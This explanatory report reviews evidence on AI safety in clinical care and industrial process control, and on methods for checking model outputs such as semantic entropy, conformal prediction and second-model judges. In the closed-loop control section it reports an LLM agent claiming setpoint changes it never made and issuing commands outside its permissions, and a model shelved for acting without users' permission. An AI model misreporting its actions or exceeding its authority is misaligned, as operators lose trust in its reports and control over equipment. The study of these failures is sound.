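### AMIE in a primary care clinic

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested a chatbot called AMIE with patients who had booked urgent primary care appointments. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and history, offered possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the doctor. Clinicians monitored the conversations and could step in if a patient was at risk. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports on the study, which appeared in *The Lancet*.

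None of the 98 conversations analysed needed a safety stop. The clinicians flagged one hallucination and provided clarification in five cases.

This is encouraging, but by the formula for failure-free trials, zero stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. At that rate, a health system that held 10,000 such conversations a year would need 300 stops. One hallucination in 98 conversations is compatible with a rate of nearly 5%. The true rates could be higher still if the monitors missed some dangers, and in a conversation, omissions are harder to notice than bad recommendations.

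All the patients also saw a doctor, who could correct what AMIE had missed, and the study had no comparison group without AMIE. The results therefore support using AMIE under supervision before an appointment much more strongly than using it instead of one.

One patient apparently became more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possible diagnosis, though the suggestion may have been medically reasonable. But doctors felt better prepared for the visit in three-quarters of the 44 cases where they read the transcript beforehand.

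### A randomised trial in Kenya

The strongest evidence from patient care comes from 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health. Clinical officers, who train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care, use an electronic record there. A tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o, reads what they enter and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they are free to ignore.

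*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 officers to use the same record system with AI Consult switched on or off between April and July 2025. Researchers who didn't know which group a patient was in followed up by telephone 3 and 14 days after the visit. An expert panel then decided whether the treatment had failed, for instance because the patient had returned with unresolved symptoms or needed emergency care.

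| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rates slightly favour the control group. But some clinics had far more patients in one group than the other, and after adjusting for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and an effect that large now looks unlikely.

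The tool did improve the records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher in the AI group. An earlier quality-improvement study of an almost identical tool, covering about 40,000 visits at the same clinics, also found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. But better records don't necessarily mean healthier patients, and officers could copy the tool's suggestions straight into their notes.

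The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel thought that 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Officers must have ignored some or all of the advice in at least 521 of those cases, since they followed it fully in only 195 overall. The effect may have been small partly because officers often didn't follow good advice.

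This review covered only the alerts the tool raised. The most dangerous omission would be a green signal for a patient who needed urgent care, and a sample of red alerts can't show how often that happens.

Agweyu and colleagues call AI Consult safe in their abstract, but write in the discussion that the trial could not rule out rare severe harms. Independent reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool. With 4,693 patients, that result is still compatible with the tool causing one serious event for about every 1,600 patients. The researchers report that detecting modest differences in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients. The clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool might help more, or do more harm, where supervision is weaker.

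### Advice without a clinician

People who ask a chatbot directly have no clinician to catch an omission. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product launched in January 2026. The researchers found that ChatGPT Health may fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases.

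*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* reports more reassuring results from four general models tested on 227 real patient questions. All four advised seeking care more strongly as the urgency rose, and more than 99% of the answers included a disclaimer, a referral, or both. But an answer can include a referral and still omit the urgency, for example by telling someone who needs an ambulance to "see a doctor".

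A poisoning case shows how hard it can be to establish a chatbot's role. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began having visual and auditory hallucinations.

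The man had read that bromide could replace chloride, which is true for some purposes, such as cleaning. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. If the man received a similar answer, it may have contained nothing false but left out the warning that bromide is poisonous to eat. He may also have ignored a warning, or his question may never have mentioned food.

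The doctors learned of ChatGPT's role only because the man survived and told them. If someone stays home after a chatbot's reassuring answer about chest pain and dies, the death will probably be recorded as heart disease. Even hospital incident reports depend on somebody knowing that AI was involved. The Kenyan researchers found treatment failures by telephoning thousands of patients, but nobody routinely does that for people who ask a chatbot at home.

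## How AI errors reach equipment in process control

A valve carries out every command that the plant's control system accepts, so an AI error can cause harm without a person deciding to act on it, unlike a chatbot's bad advice. Whether the error reaches a valve depends largely on where engineers have put the AI in that system.

### The control layers of a plant

The lowest layer consists of sensors, valves, pumps and automatic controllers. Most of the controllers use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Many plants add advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends setpoints to the PID controllers. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, notes that PID works poorly when several disturbances occur at once, and that APC works poorly when raw materials change greatly.

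Operators intervene when automatic control is not enough. After a fault, they interpret alarms, procedures and trends and try to move the plant to a safe state without shutting it down, as Vyas, Gill and colleagues explain in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026). Planning systems set the operators' production targets. The safety instrumented system is separate from all these layers and can override their commands.

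| Layer | What it decides | Typical time between decisions | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | What to make, and how much | Days to weeks | Recommending production targets |
| Operators | How to respond to alarms and faults | Minutes to hours | Explaining alarms and procedures |
| Optimisation | Setpoints | Minutes | Recommending setpoints, or entering them directly |
| Automatic control | Valve positions, and when pumps start and stop | Milliseconds to a minute | Writing the controller's code, or replacing the controller |

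Commands pass down through the layers, so a wrong production target can reach a valve just as a wrong setpoint can.

### Explaining alarms and procedures

Suppose an operator asks an LLM about a high-temperature alarm on a reactor and gets the answer that the safety system acts at 190 °C, when the true limit is 160 °C. The operator therefore thinks there is time to check the sensor before cutting the feed. When the temperature reaches 160 °C, the safety system floods the jacket with cold water. It has worked, but the plant loses a batch, and the false answer has caused an extra demand on the emergency cooling.

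An LLM can also invent a tag, the code that identifies an instrument or valve. Suppose the cooling valve is TV-101 and the LLM tells the operator to open TV-107. If the plant has no TV-107, the operator finds out immediately and loses little time. But if TV-107 exists and supplies steam to another vessel, the control system will accept the command and heat that vessel. Software that rejects unknown tags therefore catches only the less dangerous error. To help the operator catch a wrong tag that does exist, the assistant could show the plant's own description of the valve next to its advice, so that the operator sees "steam" before opening it.

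### Writing controller code

Many plants run their pumps and valves with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that repeat a short cycle. In each cycle, or scan, the PLC reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, tested how well LLMs write these programs. They collected 301 tasks with working programs, gave eight LLMs a written description of each task, and compared the outputs of the original and new programs after every scan. Across four ways of using the models, 84% of the new programs compiled, meaning that software could translate them into a form a computer can run. Only 72% both compiled and behaved correctly, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled was wrong. Without additional tools, the models succeeded on 87% of tasks whose original program had at most 20 lines,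 but on only 49% of those whose original program had more than 80.

In one task, the program had to store four bits and shift them one place each time a signal arrived. GPT-4o's program copied the new bit into the first place, then the first place into the second, and so on, so the new bit filled all four places. When the stored bits were 1111 and a 0 arrived, the output should have been 0111, but the program produced 0000. Two scans later, a reset made the output correct again.

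Suppose each bit holds one cooling valve open. Three valves that should stay open would get a command to close. They would barely move in two scans, which might take a fifth of a second. If the reset came an hour later, the reactor would go without cooling for that hour.

Temporary errors are easy to miss in testing. Chen and colleagues found that comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of 157 incorrect programs from five models, and comparing every fifth scan would have missed 34.

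In another 15 of the 157 programs, the main error was mishandling resets or conflicting commands. Suppose an operator presses "stop" for a reactor's feed pump while an automatic sequence is requesting "start". If the program processes the start request last, the pump keeps running. Engineers should catch this by testing such conflicts scan by scan before they load the program. A stop button that cuts the pump's power directly still provides a barrier if they miss the error.

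Chen and colleagues also had each model write five programs, repair those that didn't compile, and use tests it had written to choose one. This raised the success rate from 75% to 83%. But about 12% of the programs that compiled were wrong with either method, so engineers still have as much reason to check a program that compiles.

These results don't show whether a model that succeeds once would succeed again, because the researchers scored one program for each combination of task, model and method. Half of the tasks had tests of 15 scans or fewer, which may miss an error that appears only after a long run. The tests also ran without a plant, so they couldn't show what a wrong output would do to equipment. *PLCWorld* (2026) addresses this by running LLM-written programs in a simulated plant and scoring safety violations as well as task success.

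The risk also depends on how much the assistant is allowed to do with its code. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant whose permissions can range from chatting to deploying code on the plant. The engineer keeps control of each step that has physical effects.

### Recommending setpoints

An AI that recommends setpoints can fail when plant conditions differ from those in its training data. In a hypothetical example, a model was trained on three years of data from a reactor with a clean cooling jacket. Scale has since built up in the jacket, so it removes less heat. The model recommends an 8% higher feed rate, which the reactor handled easily last year, and the operator accepts. The temperature controller compensates by opening the cooling valve fully. On the next warm day, the reactor needs more cooling than the fully open valve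 can provide, and it overheats.

A limit on the feed rate wouldn't stop this error, because the new rate is within the normal range. An alarm on the valve's position would be more useful, since a valve that is 95% open means the reactor has almost no spare cooling capacity. If the operator ignores that alarm, the safety system is the last barrier.

Faulty sensors can mislead both the AI and the ordinary controller. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, then purifies the acetone in a distillation column. In one scenario, the reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. The pressure should be 3.0 bar, so the ordinary controller restricts the hydrogen vent to bring the reading back up. The true pressure would be 4.2 bar by the time the sensor showed 3.0, but at 4.0 bar a safety function stops the heating and opens the vent.

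With the fault left in place and no AI involved, the simulated plant stopped about three hours later because of a high liquid level at the bottom of the distillation column. Without heating, the reactor probably converted less isopropanol, and the excess probably collected in the column. An AI or operator looking only at the column would have had to trace the problem back to a pressure sensor on another vessel.

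The safety functions in this simulation always read the true pressure. If the safety system in a real plant shared the faulty sensor, it would read 3.0 bar and not respond.

### Acting in a closed loop

If an AI acts without waiting for approval, delay becomes a hazard in its own right, because it can turn a reasonable correction into an oscillation. In this constructed example, a disturbance leaves a reactor 10 degrees too hot, and every minute a controller corrects 80% of the deviation it reads. If xₙ is the deviation after n minutes and the readings are current:

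xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − 0.8xₙ

The deviation falls from 10 degrees to 2, and then to 0.4. If the readings are two minutes old:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − 0.8xₙ₋₂

Now the controller continues to cool the reactor after the temperature has returned to normal. The temperature drops to almost 16 degrees below normal, climbs to more than 21 degrees above it, and swings further each time. With this delay, the swings die out only if the controller corrects less than about 62% of the deviation per minute. A limit on how fast the AI may move the valve can contain the swings, and a conventional controller can take over if they continue.

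LLMs are prone to this problem because they take time to produce an answer and may evaluate their last action too early. In one version of the OperAItor experiment, the model could make a new decision every five minutes during a fault, but the reactor's pressure took 33 minutes to settle after a setpoint change. If there was little improvement after five minutes, the model might make a larger change, and then another, before the first had taken full effect.

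The experiment tested whether LLMs could keep the simulated plant running through 20 combinations of faults, such as failed pumps and leaks. The models could change setpoints, start standby pumps and operate some auxiliary equipment, but they couldn't override the safety functions. Vyas and Mercangöz compared several ways of checking the models' proposals. The table gives the results for GPT-5 nano when it could make repeated decisions.

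| Control of the plant | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| No AI | 18 |
| AI, with a check only that the command is valid | 9 |
| AI, with review by the same LLM | 11 |
| AI, with written rules for acceptable actions | 5 |
| AI, with a simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 |
| AI, with both rules and simulation | 6 |

Even without a serious check, the AI halved the number of stops. Five stops may be close to the minimum, because in four scenarios the condenser lost most of its cooling and no single action that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant running.

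Having the LLM review its own proposals didn't help. It approved some actions that preceded a stop and rejected others that might have prevented one. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, showed the same pattern in a different version of the experiment. It had 13 stops with no serious check, 15 with self-review and 7 with written rules.

In this experiment, the plant usually stopped because a safety function reached its limit and shut it down. The results therefore measure how well the AI keeps production going, not how often it would cause an accident.

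The differences between the checks are also less certain than they look, because the researchers ran each combination only once. At best, the written rules saved four scenarios that the basic check lost, with no differences in the other direction. If the two checks were equally good, all four differences would still favor the same check by chance one time in eight.

This experiment differs from a real plant most in its timing, because the researchers paused the simulated plant while the LLM was deciding. When the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column failed, the plant stopped about seven minutes later if nobody acted. In a separate test, the monitoring software took up to two minutes to confirm this fault. That would leave about five minutes for the LLM to propose an action, for the checks to approve it and for the plant to respond. *From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes handing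 control to the safety system if the AI hasn't produced a safe plan by a deadline.

The simulation check also benefited from using an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its faults, which would not be available for a real plant. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) describes a more realistic set-up, in which the checking simulation has no access to the true disturbance. The paper also counts an orderly shutdown as a failure.

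An LLM agent can also be wrong about what it has done. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports 14 live runs in which an agent adjusted the setpoints of an air-conditioning system. The agent brought the temperature or humidity into the target range in 12 of them. But in at least four runs, it reported setpoint changes that it hadn't made. In one run, it issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, and for four of these it gave values it claimed to have read back from the system. Twice it saw that the setpoint hadn't moved and attributed the difference to the plant.

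Such a report is a hallucination, like an invented blood test in a clinical note, and it has the same physical effect as an omission. The room drifts from its target while the agent's messages suggest that someone is correcting it. Operators should therefore check the control system's own record of commands instead of relying on the agent's account.

The agent also tried to do things it had no permission to do. A safety layer refused 25 of its 61 commands, 15 of them because they named a setpoint that was off limits in that run. Eleven of those 15 named the chilled-water setpoint. The agent's information about the plant included a recommendation to adjust this setpoint together with the supply-air setpoint, so the requests may have been good engineering, but the agent had no authority to make the change. More capable general agents can also exceed their authorised scope. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1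 Astra in September 2026 partly because it went ahead with tasks without users' permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

### Learning controllers in working plants

The best-known AI controller in a chemical plant uses reinforcement learning rather than an LLM. In reinforcement learning, software tries many actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to get a higher score. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the controller, which controls a distillation column at a Japanese plant formerly owned by JSR and now owned by ENEOS Materials.

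Operators used to adjust two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and neither PID nor APC could do this well enough. The companies trained the AI on a simulator and compared its choices with past and live plant data. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and manually entered the ones they accepted. The AI controlled the valves directly only after those six months, within fixed limits and with the plant's existing interlocks still active.

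The AI system at an ENEOS Materials plant ran for 35 days (840 hours) in early 2022 without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that, after almost a year of testing, ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the system. During the testing, it used 40% less steam than operators had used to maintain the liquid level manually, but that figure doesn't apply to the whole plant's steam use. At a Yokogawa conference in 2026, an ENEOS manager said that the system had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

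All of these results come from the two companies. The Control Global article is part of conference coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, and it relays the manager's presentation rather than an outside audit. Still, ENEOS probably wouldn't have kept the AI for four years if the column had regularly produced substandard butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber.

The record is better evidence of useful performance than of safety. By the formula for failure-free trials, 840 hours without a failure is compatible with one failure every 280 hours, or every 12 days. Four years of continuous operation without a failure would be compatible with one about every 16 months. IEC's limit for an ordinary control system is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and demonstrating that a system meets it would take about 34 years without a dangerous failure. The manager's principle that "the AI model was never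 the only safety barrier" is consistent with these figures.

This record isn't evidence that an LLM would be reliable, because the two kinds of AI fail in different ways. The column's controller turns sensor readings into positions for two valves. It can choose a bad position, but it can't invent a tag, misquote a limit or report a change it never made, as an LLM can. Engineers can cap the controller's outputs and compare its choices with months of operators' decisions on the same task. An LLM can read a procedure and respond to a pump failure it wasn't trained on, but this flexibility means engineers have far more possible outputs to test.

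Narrow controllers also have weaknesses. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute, says the key to reinforcement learning is designing the reward function, the rule that scores the AI's actions. In a hypothetical case, the rule rewards a steady liquid level and low steam use but ignores valve wear. The AI might then move a valve back and forth thousands of times a day for a tiny saving, until the valve sticks. A limit on valve movements would prevent this if the designers had thought to include one.

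The simulator may also differ from the plant, and the plant can change. Yokogawa reports that the same model kept working after maintenance and modifications at the ENEOS plant. This is useful evidence about those modifications, but a larger change, such as a new raw material, could still put the column in conditions the AI was not trained on.

Yokogawa has since moved to a larger plant, Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. The company says that several of its AI agents, which use the same algorithm, now control acid gas removal there (Yokogawa, 2025). This process uses chemicals called amines to remove gases such as hydrogen sulphide, which is highly toxic, from natural gas. In initial results, the process used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa announced these figures in October 2025,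 while a detailed evaluation was still under way, and didn't state in the announcement how long the comparison had lasted.

The companies' accounts of ENEOS and Fadhili mention no accident or near miss caused by the AI. But these accounts are mostly press releases and a conference talk, where a company would have little reason to mention that an interlock had stopped a bad valve command.

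## Checking outputs with software and with people

ENEOS could let its AI move valves without approval because fixed limits and interlocks were in place as a backup. Clinical notes have no equivalent of an interlock, so an error in a draft goes into the record unless software or a person finds it.

### Semantic entropy

A model that is guessing will often guess differently if someone asks again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a test, building on an earlier paper by three of them. Their software puts the same question to a model several times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "allergic to penicillin" and "has a penicillin allergy" count as one. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is:

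H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a doctor's software gets ten answers to the question of what a patient is allergic to. Seven answers mean penicillin, two mean no allergies and one means aspirin. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The developer chooses a cutoff, and the software sends any question with a higher entropy to a person.

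The method works with any model and needs no retraining. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that, on general questions, the method was consistently better at finding errors than the probabilities of individual words.

Results on medical questions are weaker. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer exam questions eight times each. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong answer had higher entropy, meaning it was less certain, 64 to 70% of the time, depending on the exam, compared with 50% expected by chance.

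Much of the problem is that models can be consistently wrong. On the MedQA exam, all eight answers agreed for 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. Entropy was zero in every case, so no cutoff could separate the wrong answers from the right ones. On a harder, expert-level exam, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The cause may be a misconception in the training data or a false entry in the patient's record, which the model repeats every time.

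Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the model would keep its unanimous answers when challenged. Their software searched for evidence against each answer, then asked the model again with that evidence included. Across three exams, the model abandoned 14 to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5% of its right ones. The challenge can reveal some errors that entropy can't, but the model kept most of its wrong answers. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without new evidence changed none of the 746 answers. The full check took a median of 114 seconds per question, which is too long for most consultations.

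Some hospitals may set a model to always give the same output for the same input, because this makes its behaviour easier to audit. Rewording a question might then reveal an error, but repeating it would not. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, asked several models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening or treatment. They asked each question in two wordings with the same meaning. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-70B, was right 95.3% of the time on the first wording. For 16 questions, it was right with one wording and made a clinically significant error with the other.

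A doctor who asked one of those 16 questions would have no way of knowing that the answer depended on the phrasing. But rewording the question is a poor safety check. An oncologist found 48 clinically significant errors among the answers to the first wording, and the study's figures imply that at most about half of them changed when the question was reworded. The prompt also listed the permitted answers, which may have made the model look more consistent than it would be with open questions.

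### Conformal prediction

A hospital can't tell from an entropy of 0.80 how often answers with that score are wrong. Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers, called calibration cases, to turn a model's scores into a limit on its error rate. For example, a hospital might have 1,000 calibration cases and permit 5% error.

For each case, the software records a score that is higher when the model gave the correct diagnosis a lower probability, for example 1 minus that probability. It sorts the 1,000 scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position 0.95 × 1,001 = 950.95, rounded up to 951. Suppose that score is 0.92. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.92 or less, which means a probability of at least 8%. If the list has one entry, the system can offer it as an answer, but if there are several, a doctor has to choose.

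The guarantee assumes that the 1,001 cases are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrived carries no information about them. The new patient's correct diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. The probability that it falls within the first 951, and so is on the list, is 951/1,001, or just over 95%. Using the 950th score as the cutoff would give 94.9%, slightly too low.

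The 5% error rate is guaranteed only as an average over patients. Suppose 900 of the next 1,000 patients speak the doctor's language and 100 need an interpreter. The list might miss the diagnosis for 27 of the 900 and 23 of the 100. The total is 50 in 1,000, or 5%, but the error rate for patients who need an interpreter is 23%. A hospital can calibrate separately for these patients if it has enough of their cases, but calibration can't guarantee an error rate for any individual.

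The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases, the actual error rate would usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. If the hospital opens a new clinic or updates the model, the new cases may no longer be exchangeable with the old ones. In that case the guarantee no longer holds, and no warning appears on the screen.

The limit applies to all lists together, so the error rate can be higher among lists with one entry, which a doctor is most likely to trust. Suppose 600 of 1,000 lists have one entry, and 45 of the 50 misses are among them. Then 7.5% of the one-entry lists are wrong, compared with 5% of all lists.

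For this reason, Wang and colleagues used a related method that limits the error rate among the questions a system chooses to answer. It tests different cutoffs on the calibration questions and accepts one only if it produces fewer errors than would be likely if the true error rate were above the limit. On the same exam, a simpler calibration method with a 10% error target had produced 15.7% error because it treated unanimous and disputed answers as one group. The method Wang and colleagues used found no acceptable cutoff until the researchers separated the two kinds of answers.

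### Abstention

A system that declines uncertain questions, or refers them to a person, answers fewer questions but answers them more accurately. The next table shows this tradeoff for the MedQA questions on which the model's first eight answers agreed.

| Rule | Share of questions answered | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 13.4% |
| Limit of 15% error | 55% | 9.0% |
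| Limit of 10% error, more calibration data | 22% | 6.5% |

The system would have met the 15% error limit even if it had answered every question, but the method allowed it to answer only 55% because there were too few calibration questions to show that the limit would be met. With more calibration questions, it could answer 89%. To reduce its error rate to 6.5%, the system had to refer almost four in five questions. Larger models would probably do much better, but they face the same trade-off between making fewer errors and answering more questions.

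Abstention also depends on how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In the Finnish study, two versions of Llama were about equally accurate in a multiple-choice test, at 95.0 and 95.7%. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 percentage points for one and 12 for the other, which was underconfident. If a hospital set both to refer any answer below 90% confidence to doctors, the underconfident version would probably refer many more correct answers. A cutoff therefore has to be reset, or at least retested, when the model changes.

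*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, a 2025 paper, reports both a benefit and a danger of letting software decline to answer. A false negative is a failure to detect a condition that the patient has. One plausible reason for the increase is that a doctor may take the lack of a warning as reassurance, even when the software has declined to judge. The screen should therefore distinguish "no sign of disease" from "not assessed".

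### Retrieval and links to sources

Retrieval software searches a set of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model, which writes its answer from them. The developer can require the model to refuse to answer when the search finds nothing. For questions about a patient, the documents are the patient's notes, test results and letters, and the software can link each sentence of the answer to the passage it came from.

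Scout, a system developed at Duke University's health service, provides links that open the original note with the relevant text highlighted. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinicians and other staff complete ten tasks each, such as preparing a patient's case for a cancer meeting, half with Scout and half with the record alone. Scout reduced the average time from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes. Senior physicians who didn't know which method had produced the work rated the Scout results about as accurate as the others and slightly more complete.

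These times are encouraging because the participants were told to verify what Scout wrote, and the times include the wait for its answers. But the evaluating physicians had also written the tasks, and a study of 20 participants across seven specialties can't show how carefully a tired doctor would check Scout's answers in the second year of use.

A link to the source makes a false statement easier to find if someone opens it and it leads to the right passage. Links help much less with statements that were once true but no longer are. Scout sometimes cited outdated information that a newer note contradicted. Omitted facts have no link to check, because there is no sentence to attach one to.

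### Review by a second model

A second model can compare every claim with the record, which few doctors have time to do. It can also improve advice, as the multi-model results in NOHARM showed. Duke's researchers used GPT-4.1 to check each claim in Scout's answers against the patient's chart, much as Gemini did for Stanford's ChatEHR.

The researchers then checked the judge by hand on the answers for five patients, which contained 187 claims.

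| Judge's verdict | Claims | What the human check found |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | All 170 supported |
| Unsupported | 17 | 11 supported by the chart, 6 not properly supported |

Of the 17 claims the judge flagged, 11 were false alarms. In several cases, the judge missed evidence that Scout had correctly cited, and in others it marked a reasonable paraphrase as an error. Two of the remaining six claims were factually correct but lacked a proper citation, and the other four were wrong.

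So a hospital shouldn't use the judge's count as Scout's error rate. The same caution applies to other systems. If Gemini had wrongly flagged claims as often as Scout's judge did, ChatEHR's true figure would be about 0.8 unsupported claims per summary instead of 2.33. The two judges' false-alarm rates needn't match, but the difference shows how much these figures depend on the judge.

The judge did better as a filter, since it passed no unsupported claims in this sample. A person would have had to check only 17 of the 187 claims. By the formula for failure-free trials, the error rate among passed claims could still be as high as 1.8% after 170 correct passes, and perhaps higher, because claims about the same patient aren't independent.

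False alarms also occurred in the Finnish study, where automatic grading software marked 78 answers wrong and an oncologist judged 15 of them acceptable. People are inconsistent too. When the oncologist who had written the reference answers repeated the work two months later, only 87.4% of the answers were the same. The researchers removed the questions whose answers differed, probably including some of the hardest ones.

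### What a careful reader leaves behind

The GPT-4 notes that Asgari and colleagues tested contained about 187 major hallucinations per 1,000 notes (no relation to the 187 claims from Scout). Suppose doctors catch 90% of them:

187 × (1 − 0.9) = 18.7

About 19 major hallucinations remain in 1,000 signed notes. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would sign off on about two of these errors a week. The 90% figure is an assumption, and experiments on automation bias suggest it is too high.

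Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, which may clash with what the doctor remembers, because the doctor has to think of something the note doesn't mention. Checking for them fully also takes more reading. A check for false additions covers the 29 sentences of an average note, while a full check for omissions covers the 110 sentences of its transcript, which most doctors won't read. There were about 636 major omissions per 1,000 notes, so if doctors caught half of them, about 318 would remain.

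Software could help most here, because a program can go through all 110 sentences consistently. It then has to identify which of the missing ones matter, because the doctor will soon ignore it if it flags every remark about the weather.

If a program checked each draft before the doctor did and removed 80% of the major hallucinations, about 37 would remain. How many of these the doctor misses would depend on how the two checks interact.

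| The doctor's review | Major hallucinations left per 1,000 notes |
|---|---|
| Catches 90% of what the program missed | 4 |
| Misses the same 19 errors as without the program | 19 |
| Relaxes, and catches only half of what the program missed | 19 |

In the last two cases, the program saves the doctor some corrections but leaves the record no safer. Both cases are realistic, because a doctor and a program can easily miss the same error if it is fluent, medically plausible and consistent with the surrounding text, as a false "no known drug allergies" can be. If the speech recognition dropped the patient's answer, a program that compares the note with the transcript won't detect the error, and a doctor who half remembers the conversation may not either. The two checks are more independent if the program uses a source the doctor doesn't, such as the pharmacy's list of past reactions.

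### NYU Langone's editing test

The best-known evidence on doctors' review of AI drafts comes from a test on 100 past admissions at NYU Langone. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written summaries of these hospital stays with those written by the patients' clinicians. Ten resident physicians had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary, without being told its source. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text.

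Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions, also without being told which was which. In 26% of 200 comparisons, they judged that the clinicians' version had fewer false statements, and in 9.5% they judged that the AI's version did. They saw no difference in the rest.

Lighter editing followed by more errors looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors. William Small, the lead author, told Becker's Hospital Review that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. The test doesn't establish this explanation, though, because nobody counted the errors before editing, and the AI drafts may have started with more. The software wrote them from summaries of summaries because its 2023 models could accept only short inputs, and this often confused the order of events.

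The light editing of the AI drafts also has an innocent explanation, which is that much of the difference came from text the clinicians had left out of their own drafts. The residents deleted about as much text from the AI drafts as from the clinicians' (396 and 422 characters on average), but added only 197 characters to the AI drafts, compared with 359 to the clinicians'. The senior physicians also rated the edited AI versions as more complete.

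Small and colleagues show only that more false content remained in the AI summaries after three minutes of editing by a resident. In 43 of the 52 comparisons that favoured the clinicians, the difference was slight, and the researchers didn't assess whether any of the errors could have harmed a patient. Stanford University (2026) describes the AI summaries in its pilot as safe, but TechTarget reports that only 11 physicians took part.

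### Automation bias under controlled conditions

Researchers can isolate automation bias by planting errors in the AI's advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. The group given errors did significantly worse, by 14 percentage points according to Wang and colleagues.

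The training didn't make these physicians immune to bad advice. But they were compared with physicians who received good advice, not with physicians who received none, so part of the gap may exist because good advice helped the other group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* addresses this with a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below its starting level.

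Experience offers some protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
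|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

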